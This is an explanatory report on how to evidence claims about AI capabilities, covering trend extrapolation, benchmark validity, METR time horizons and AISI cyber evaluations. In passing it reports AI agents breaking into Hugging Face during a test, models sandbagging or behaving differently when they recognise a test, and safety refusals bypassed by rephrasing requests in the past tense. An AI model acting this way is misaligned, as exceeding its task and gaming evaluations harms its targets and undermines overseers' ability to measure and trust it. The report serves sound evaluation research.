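# From forecast to test to use: standards of evidence for claims about AI capabilities

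## Three kinds of evidence about what an AI system can do

A capability claim states that an AI system can do a specific task, under specific conditions, at a specific rate of success. "This model can find security flaws in software" is incomplete because it lacks the conditions and the rate. Capability claims matter because people act on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, notes that companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on capability tests. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

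The evidence behind a capability claim comes in three kinds. Extrapolation means using a measured trend to infer what systems not yet built or tested will do. A controlled evaluation is a test in which the evaluator fixes the task, the tools, the budget and the scoring. Deployment evidence is what people observe a system doing, or changing, when it is used outside a test, including inside the company that built it. Each kind supports a different sort of claim, and mistakes arise when someone treats one kind as another, such as by reading a trend line as a prediction for a specific date, or success in a controlled evaluation as evidence that a threat already exists.

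### A curve, a test network and an intrusion

Software security shows the differences well because all three kinds of evidence exist for it. A vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an outsider can take advantage of, and an exploit is a working technique for doing so. An attacker has to find a vulnerability and then exploit it, and taking over a company's network usually requires chaining many such steps together.

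The rising curve comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models on a set of security tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. From the models' success rates, AISI calculates a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated rate, here 80%. In February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow nearly sixfold at the newer rate but not quite threefold at the older one. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends by a wide margin. Such a curve is a good reason to expect that coming models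 will manage longer attacks, and for defenders to prepare. It cannot show when that will happen, and AISI itself calls the fitted line neither a prediction nor a law.

A success in a test network is stronger evidence for a narrower claim. In spring 2026, for *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI tested models on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. This shows that a current system can carry out such an attack under the test's conditions. AISI explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that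 Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it has network access, but could not say for sure how it would fare against well-defended ones.

The real intrusion comes from a November 2025 report, cited by Bengio and colleagues, in which an AI developer disclosed that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of a break-in, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. If the report is accurate, it establishes something no test can, which is that somebody wanted to do this, had the means, and did it to a target that no evaluator had prepared. But one intrusion is not enough to establish how often such attempts succeed or what the same attacker would have managed without AI. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, had found no report of an AI system carrying out an attack alone from beginning to end. The section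 on deployment evidence discusses a later case to set against that finding, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test.

### Ability, tendency, reliability and effect

The word "can" refers to at least four different properties, and the same evidence may be strong for one and worthless for another.

Ability is what a system can do, and how well, in specific conditions. Tendency, which researchers also call propensity, is what it does when the choice is open. For example, a model that can attack a network may or may not do so without being told to. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack, so the 3 successes in 10 attempts are evidence of ability but not of tendency. The two are easy to confuse because people tend to retell a dramatic demonstration of ability as a story about what the system wanted.

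Reliability is how consistently a system performs. Bengio and colleagues report that in late 2025 the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but the same systems succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take about 25 minutes. Which figure matters depends on the use. Suppose a system's true success rate against a network like "The Last Ones" is 30%, and that attempts are independent of each other. An attacker who can try ten times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An attacker who gets only one try, because the first alarm locks them out, gets through 30% of the time. A company would probably not give a routine job to a system with that success rate.

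A model's effect on the world depends on all of this and on factors outside the model, such as who uses it, how much they spend and what others have already done. The software library curl is an example. It is among the most heavily audited programs in existence, and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over it before Mythos Preview scanned it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the new model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The effect was very small because there was little left to find, even though Epoch AI judges the model to be very capable at finding flaws.

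A real-world effect also may not show what an AI system can do alone. If people and an AI system broke into a company together, the break-in shows that they could do it together, but not how much the system could have done by itself. In the break-in reported in November 2025, humans contributed 10–20% of the effort, and that may have been the hard part.

The term "capability evaluation" is ambiguous. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, point out that developers and regulators use it for tests of whether a system is safe to release, while firms that might buy the system use it for tests of whether the system can take over a particular task.

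### The evaluation gap

AI systems often do well in tests and then disappoint in use, or cause harm that no test revealed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap: performance before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be afterwards. They trace it to three causes.

Some tests do not measure the ability they are meant to, a problem researchers call a lack of construct validity. On a multiple-choice exam, a model can use a shortcut to choose the right answer, and a model whose training data included the exam may recall the answers.

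Even a sound test leaves out the users and the setting. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more dependable models. In security, results from tests in which the model reads a program's source code do not carry over reliably to targets whose code the attacker cannot see, and most tests cover one skill at a time instead of a whole attack. Results can also differ between two tests of what looks like the same skill. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

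The remaining cause is that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose system. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and check that they do, but researchers later found that putting a request in the past tense could be enough to get an answer.

A test score can overstate or understate what an AI system does in use. Scores often overstate practical usefulness. In one study, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before they could use it in a real project. For dangerous capabilities, scores can be too low, because a human attacker can help a model past an obstacle that would have made it fail an automated test. Third parties have reportedly got stronger hacking performance out of some models than pre-release testing had found, by building better supporting software around them. AISI's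 time horizons are low by design, since the institute caps each task at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) to keep results comparable over the years. In its test network it allowed 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. Anyone who quotes a score should therefore give a reason for treating it as too high or too low.

### How far the comparison with drug trials goes

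Medicine handles a similar problem by testing new drugs in established stages. Researchers first give the drug to a small group of people, mainly to check safety and dose (phase 1). They then look for signs that it works in patients (phase 2) and compare it with a placebo or the existing treatment in a large trial, usually with random assignment (phase 3). Monitoring continues after approval, when rare side effects come to light. Researchers also distinguish efficacy, whether a treatment works under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, whether it works in ordinary practice, where patients forget doses and doctors prescribe it to people the trial excluded.

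Much of this applies to AI. A controlled evaluation with expert prompting, good tools and ample computing power is close to an efficacy trial. Effectiveness concerns what happens when ordinary users or criminals get hold of the system. As in phased trials, success at one stage justifies moving to the next, more expensive stage, but not yet the final claim.

The comparison fails in at least two ways, though. First, a molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy shelf, whereas an AI model may change while people are still arguing about its results. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). It took over "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3, and in 3 of 10 it also completed a second network that the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete. With only ten attempts, chance could account for part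 of the difference. But Epoch AI, which combined about fifteen security benchmarks, also found the version that partner organisations received in April 2026 much stronger than the early one, and it attributes part of the public dispute about the model to people comparing different versions under one name. Second, a phase 3 trial can take years, but the leaders of the Safety Report explained in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that even a yearly report could no longer keep up, so they had started to issue interim updates.

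The other failure is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to do this. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use evaluation awareness. Experiments have also produced sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Drug trials use placebos because patients may know they are in a trial, but the drug itself cannot respond to being tested. AI evaluations may therefore need a safeguard that drug trials do not, against the system performing worse because it is being measured.

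### A sequence without a standard

The sequence from extrapolation to controlled evaluation to deployment evidence is a reconstruction from practice, not an agreed standard. Burden and colleagues surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted the field into six paradigms, from benchmarking to the study of real-world impact, which they present as their own attempt to map it. Their scheme includes a similar distinction between designing tasks, sampling them from realistic use, and observing a system in actual operation. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 opinion post on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for testing throughout a system's life and treats the tests for different settings as still to be developed.

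The closest thing to a precedent for using the three kinds together comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do autonomously. Its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, sets out a plan to assess whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its most advanced systems. The inputs are real-world impacts, capability evaluations, extrapolation and information that METR requests from the companies. METR does not say that any of these must come before another.

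The three kinds of evidence do not always arrive in order. The intrusion that the AI developer reported in November 2025 came some months before any model had completed AISI's simulated attack. Vulnerability finding is an even clearer case, because the effect appeared before anyone had a test that could have predicted it. When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their own software, the number of serious flaws on public record at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. As of June, the best models were already near the maximum score on every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code.

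The missing test would have shown what caused the jump. Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the jump may reflect a better model, far more money spent on looking, or both. Epoch AI leaves open whether older models could have found the same flaws. Separating the two explanations would require giving an older and a newer model the same code and budget, then counting the flaws each one finds.

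## Stating a capability claim so that it can be tested

Before comparing an older and a newer model on the same code, researchers have to decide which versions to run, how much computing power to give each, and what counts as a flaw. Writing these decisions down turns a loose statement such as "AI is getting better at finding security flaws" into a claim that a test can contradict.

A testable capability claim has eight parts: the system and its version, the task, who or what operates the system, the tools and budget, the comparison group, the success rate, the date, and the result that would count against the claim. The system usually includes more than a model. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the invented example of a law firm that wants an AI assistant to draft research memos. The firm would have to test a model together with a legal database, search settings,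 a prompt, a citation checker and a written procedure for the lawyers who review each memo. If any of these changes, the old results may no longer apply.

The task needs a rule for which cases belong to it, and the label "legal research" does not provide one. The firm in the example includes only requests that are in English, concern Ontario employment law, state the relevant dates and facts, and ask either whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice an employee should get.

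Published schemes cover most of the eight parts. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* reduces measurement tasks to a template, the amount of a concept in a population of instances. Reynolds describes each study by its object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Neither scheme has a separate place for the comparison group or for the result that would count against the claim. A claim about uplift (how much better or faster people do a task with an AI system than without it) needs a comparison group. If nobody names the result that would count against a claim, people can treat almost any outcome as support.

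### One sentence, three claims

"AI can help a novice make a pathogen" combines at least three claims, about knowledge, laboratory performance and real-world harm, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What to measure | Comparison | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: the model correctly answers practical questions that a novice would face | Share of answers that specialists mark correct, on unpublished questions | Novices with a search engine | The model does no better than the novices |
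| Laboratory performance: novices who use the model complete more laboratory work | Share of novices who finish harmless stand-in procedures within a time limit | Novices whom the researchers randomly assign to work without the model | Completion rates do not differ by a margin that the researchers set beforehand |
| Real-world harm: access to the model makes attacks more likely or more severe | Attempts, their outcomes, and what the model contributed | What the same people would have managed without the model | Hard to specify, since a lack of known attacks may mean few attempts or poor detection |

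The knowledge test leaves out the novice, who might ask the wrong questions, misread a correct answer or lack the manual skill to act on it. The laboratory test includes those obstacles but removes others, since the organisers supply the materials and the participants have nothing to hide. An experiment on the harm itself would be unethical, so the evidence has to come from incidents and from separate studies of the remaining obstacles, such as getting materials and escaping notice. The section on tests with real users describes a randomized trial of the laboratory claim.

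### Kinds of validity

Each row of the table pairs a claim with a measurement, and the pairing can fail in several ways. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures using ideas from psychological testing. It first distinguishes a criterion, which is directly observable, from a construct, which is not. Accuracy on the exercises in an algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. The paper's main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

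Content validity is whether the test covers the relevant material. Experts wrote the GPQA questions, which helps, but their choice of topics may have left out parts of each science. External validity is whether a result holds in other settings, such as when the questions are open-ended. Criterion validity is whether the score correlates with something observable that matters, measured at the same time (concurrent validity) or later (predictive validity). "GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark" compared models with human experts but did not check whether scores predict later performance on specialized exams.

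Salaudeen and colleagues divide construct validity, whether a test measures the ability it is meant to, into three parts. The structure of the test should match the structure of the ability (structural validity). Scores should agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and should not merely reflect a different ability (discriminant validity). GPQA is weak on discriminant validity because a model might do well by reasoning or by remembering a lot of science. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score, for example if an employer replaces staff with a system that is only good at multiple-choice questions.

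How much each kind of validity matters depends on the claim. The claim that a model can answer more questions like those in GPQA needs only content and external validity. The claim that it would pass a PhD qualifying exam also needs criterion validity. The claim that it has general reasoning ability needs all five kinds, and a GPQA score alone is far from enough to establish them. So calling GPQA simply valid or invalid would be a mistake. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

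Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), by members of the same team, turns this into three questions for officials: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? The answers can have legal consequences because, as Salaudeen and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as one indicator for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and so carry extra obligations.

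A capability claim can satisfy construct validity when its target is specific enough. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible marks, and specialists can grade the same images. The paper still calls for separate evidence before a clinic uses the software to guide treatment.

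### A review of 445 benchmarks

Few benchmarks for language models come close to that standard. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search cut these to 2,189 papers, and screening by a language model cut them to 522. Then 29 experts read those papers, kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

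Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) describes the habit behind this, which is that researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a test without working out which version of the concept they mean.

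The benchmarks often used questions chosen for convenience. At least 27% relied partly on readily available material, and around two in five reused existing data. Bean and colleagues show why this matters with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how it handles large numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so many published rankings may rest on differences that chance could produce. Just over half offered any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

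The review makes eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, for instance by testing separately whether a model can follow the required answer format.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. Report the weaknesses of any dataset the benchmark reuses.
5. Check whether models have seen the questions in training, and keep some questions secret.
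6. Report uncertainty and compare models statistically.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Explain why the score is evidence about the phenomenon.

The seventh matters a great deal for dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses to answer a biology question scores zero on it, but the refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

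The percentages are approximate because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and its coverage ends before the long, multi-step tests that AISI ran on Mythos Preview. It is therefore good evidence about academic benchmarks up to 2024 but much weaker evidence about the tests behind release decisions in 2026.

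### What gives a word like "reasoning" its meaning

Bean and colleagues tell researchers to define what they measure, but they do not settle where a definition of "reasoning" should come from. One tradition, the inferential account that educational measurement theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed, puts little weight on the source of the definition. An evaluator in this tradition judges whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score by listing the assumptions behind it and checking each one.

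Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks this leaves out the main question, which is what the evaluator is measuring. He draws on Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a nomological network, a set of expected relations between an ability, other abilities and observable tasks. The name of an ability gets its meaning from the ability's place in this network. In one established theory of human cognition, reasoning includes tasks such as continuing a number sequence, and people who reason well also tend to have good working memory, but reasoning should be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. Freiesleben wants researchers to write down such a network, build a benchmark for each task, and then check whether scores across many models follow the expected pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model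 evaluations* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematics. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree.

This approach is attractive because the network can turn out to be wrong. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which is not what the human theory predicts. Either the benchmarks are bad or the human network does not fit language models, and researchers cannot tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. That seems reasonable for now, but if researchers always blame the benchmark, the network can never be shown to be wrong. Mukundan and colleagues warn that even when several indicators agree, they may do so only because they share a bias. Benchmarks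 could share one if the answers to all of them leaked into training data.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Salaudeen and colleagues, who work largely in the inferential tradition, also call for a nomological network when a claim is about a construct, and they say the field does not yet have an explicit one for AI. Freiesleben expects inferential methods to become more useful once researchers understand the constructs better. The practical difference is in which claims need a network. The claim "This model reasons like a biologist" needs a theory of biological reasoning, while "Novices with this model complete more laboratory procedures than novices without it" does not. Until somebody builds and tests that theory, the first claim adds little to the scores behind it.

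### Why two sound inferences may not combine

People usually care about scores because of what they might imply for use. They often reason from score to ability and then from ability to use. Each step may have good evidence, but Reynolds argues that this is not enough to support the whole inference from score to use.

Projectibility concerns whether the evidence justifies extending a result from observed cases to particular unobserved ones. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations always fit more than one generalization. If a model does well on legal questions that come with all the relevant documents, it may be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering questions when someone supplies the documents. Both descriptions fit every score so far, but they lead to different predictions about a request for which the system must find the documents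 itself. Testing it on more questions that come with the documents would not help to decide between them.

A chain of evidence can fail even when every finding in it is true, because none of the studies tested for an important kind of error. Suppose a model answers 90% of such questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product built on it. Suppose the product also fails to find a crucial precedent in 20% of cases, and the lawyers' procedure does not include searching for missing ones. Then a fifth of the reviewed memos are seriously defective, and neither study would have detected the problem because neither looked at missing precedents. Something similar has happened in practice. Reynolds cites companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested two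 leading products, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

A subtler failure can occur when the studies do match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether a draft has a defect, and Z whether the final memo has one after review. The chance of a defective memo at a given score is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. One study may measure how scores relate to draft defects, P(D | B), and another how well review works on average, P(Z | D). But the formula needs P(Z | D, B), which is how well review works on drafts from systems with that particular score. The average is a safe substitute only if the score has no further bearing on review once the state of the draft is known.

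Reviewers' average catch rate can badly mispredict how many defective memos remain after review. In an invented example, a low-scoring system produces 180 defective drafts out of 1,000, mostly with fake citations, and reviewers catch 175 of them. A high-scoring system produces 20 out of 1,000, mostly with missing precedents, and reviewers catch 5. Reviewers have therefore caught 180 of the 200 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that rate to the high-scoring system predicts that 2 defective memos will remain, but 15 do. That is three times as many as the 5 left by the low-scoring system, even though the high-scoring system produced fewer defective drafts.

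Reynolds acknowledges that Kane's approach already allows for all this, and presents his contribution as a procedure for finding the gaps. The procedure is to compare the object, population, conditions, outcome and period at each join, then look for anything that might change the result across it. His examples show that the gaps can occur, but not how common they are. He also points out that testing the intended use directly can avoid them. If the firm samples its own requests and checks the final memos, it can decide about those memos without settling whether the model is good at legal reasoning.

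Similarly, in the pathogen example, a high score on the knowledge test and a separate finding that novices do better work with expert advice would not together provide evidence that novices do better work with the model. Novices may ask a human expert different questions than they ask the model, and the expert may notice mistakes that they never mention to the model. A trial in which novices use the model tests the claim directly.

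### Leaving the hypothesis stage

Much AI research is exploratory. Nguyen writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that deep learning researchers more often start from a working baseline and see what they discover than set out to confirm or refute a prediction. Exploration is a good way to find capabilities, but someone who tries many tasks and reports the most impressive result has only produced a hypothesis. The claim becomes more than a hypothesis when it passes a test whose measure was fixed in advance and which it could have failed. The requirement that failure be possible echoes the philosopher Karl Popper's account of falsifiability, which a later section applies to claims about deployment.

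The law firm in Reynolds's example sets its rule before it sees any results. It will accept defects in at most 3% of final memos, and it tests 200 requests of each type. The claim is supported if the upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is below 3%, and defeated if the lower bound is above 3%. A single citation in a final memo that cannot be traced to a source also defeats it. Otherwise, the claim is unresolved. In Reynolds's constructed results, memos on termination clauses have 1 defect in 200, which gives an upper bound of 2.35%, so the claim is supported. When irrelevant cases are planted among the search results, there are 2 defects in 200, which gives an upper bound of 3.11%, so the claim is unresolved. Memos on notice periods have 18 defects in 200, which gives a lower bound of 5.9%, so the claim is defeated.

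The size of the test also matters. Under this rule, the firm would need at least 99 memos without a single defect to support its claim. A trial of 50 memos could refute the claim but could not support it, even if no memo had a defect.

An unresolved claim can still justify action, as it did for the developers who added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. Salaudeen and colleagues advise decision-makers to settle how much risk they will accept before they weigh the evidence. When the possible harm is severe, the reassuring claim that the model gives novices no meaningful help may be the one that most needs to pass a test. A small trial that finds no significant difference does not establish this claim. The researchers have to say beforehand how much help would be meaningful, and then recruit enough novices to rule out an effect of that size.

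## Measuring a trend and extrapolating it

The best-known trend in AI capabilities is the growth of the time horizons that METR measures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the graph of these horizons with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

### From task times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. Knowing how many hours a human would need for the tasks a system can complete gives a manager at least a rough idea of what work it can take over, which a score of 70% does not.

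METR starts with a set of tasks. The version it adopted in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result as a pass or a fail.

METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary mean does. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have no usable measurements, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

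Next, an AI model attempts every task several times, usually six to eight. How long the model takes does not matter. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0, to the model's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

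t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 4 to 1 at 27 minutes and 1 to 1 at 289 minutes. Over the roughly 3.42 doublings from 27 to 289 minutes, the natural logarithm of the odds falls from 1.39 to 0, or about 0.41 per doubling, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. (The β in the formula is about 0.58 because it uses natural-log units of task length instead of doublings.) An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the odds are e^(−0.41 × 0.73), or 0.74 to 1, and the chance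 of success is about 43%.

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and its horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Opus 4.5, with a horizon of under five hours, should therefore complete more than four in ten eight-hour tasks, yet fail one in five tasks that take a person 27 minutes. Taken literally, the same curve would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and that a single broken task could change the result substantially.

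A 50% success rate can come from a system that reliably succeeds at some tasks and reliably fails at others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system tried a task repeatedly, all the attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Retries are therefore likely to help an attacker or a company less than they would if attempts were independent.

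### From horizons to a doubling time

To get a trend, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the horizon by the same factor, and a straight line means exponential growth. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D days, then after d days it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(d/D).

The method does not assume that the trend is exponential, because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in calculating the horizons. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than either a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a particular date.

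The doubling time is less settled than the shape. It depends on which models the fit includes and which tasks the models attempted. METR (2026), announcing Time Horizon 1.1, gave the following figures, with 95% intervals where it had them:

| Models in the fit | Original suite, 170 tasks | Revised suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using the original values for the oldest models |
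| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For the revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Most tasks stayed the same, but the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks.

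### A year of extrapolation

Suppose someone in January 2026 wanted to forecast the leading time horizon for November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5 came out. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the revised suite. In a year, that grows to about 19 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, or about 90 hours with a doubling time of 89 days. Both doubling times come from the same announcement. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which widens the forecast to roughly 10 to 210 hours.

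Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then the slower trend predicted about 7 hours and the faster one nearly 10. METR's estimate was higher, at about 12 hours, but its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so it was compatible with either trend.

Another check is when the leading model would pass 16 hours, which the faster trend put in about April 2026 and the slower one in about October. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The timing favours the faster trend. However, the task suite could not have settled the original question, because 19 hours and 90 hours are both beyond what it can measure reliably.

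*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made in mid-January. Her median prediction for the leading 50% horizon on software tasks at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. By 5 March she considered the forecast much too conservative. It had not strictly failed, since the leading horizon was 12 hours, still below her median, and the target date was ten months off. But starting from 12 hours, even the slow 196-day doubling leads to about 35 hours by the end of the year, close to her 80th percentile. Her new guess was over 100 hours, roughly what the 89-day doubling gives.

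Cotra had evidence beyond one noisy estimate. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though both projects were unusually well specified. Still, a guess of 100 hours is even harder to check than a guess of 24, and Cotra doubted that her colleagues could build enough new tasks of the same kind to measure it.

METR updated the graph on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. It also adds more open-ended tasks, including tests of judgment (discussed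 in the section on AI research).

The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Starting from 320 minutes, that rate would produce a horizon of about 54 hours after a year, which falls between the two forecasts. This figure is not directly comparable with the forecasts, because they were about a horizon on the old suite and the new doubling time comes from a different one. The smaller revision in January shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, even though most of the tasks stayed the same. Longer and more open-ended tasks could change it by more. So a doubling time of 110 days on the new suite does not show that progress has slowed from 89 days or sped up from 131. To tell whether the pace has changed, researchers would have to run the same models on both suites, as METR did with 14 models in January.

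### How far off a horizon can be

To find a model's midpoint, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot. A suite becomes saturated when the best models can do nearly all of it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving METR little basis for an upper limit on its ability. By Cotra's count, the data included 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. David Rein of METR warned on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

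Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. The January revision raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and relied on estimates of how long the rest take. Those long tasks matter most for measuring the newest models.

Barry's March 2026 research note for METR examines the error in the human task times. About 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 4. The largest of many noisy values are likely to be too high, so the tasks that METR lists as longest are probably somewhat shorter than listed, which probably inflates the highest horizons. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry could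 not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

Other errors make the estimated horizons too low. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and people who give up may have needed much longer. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

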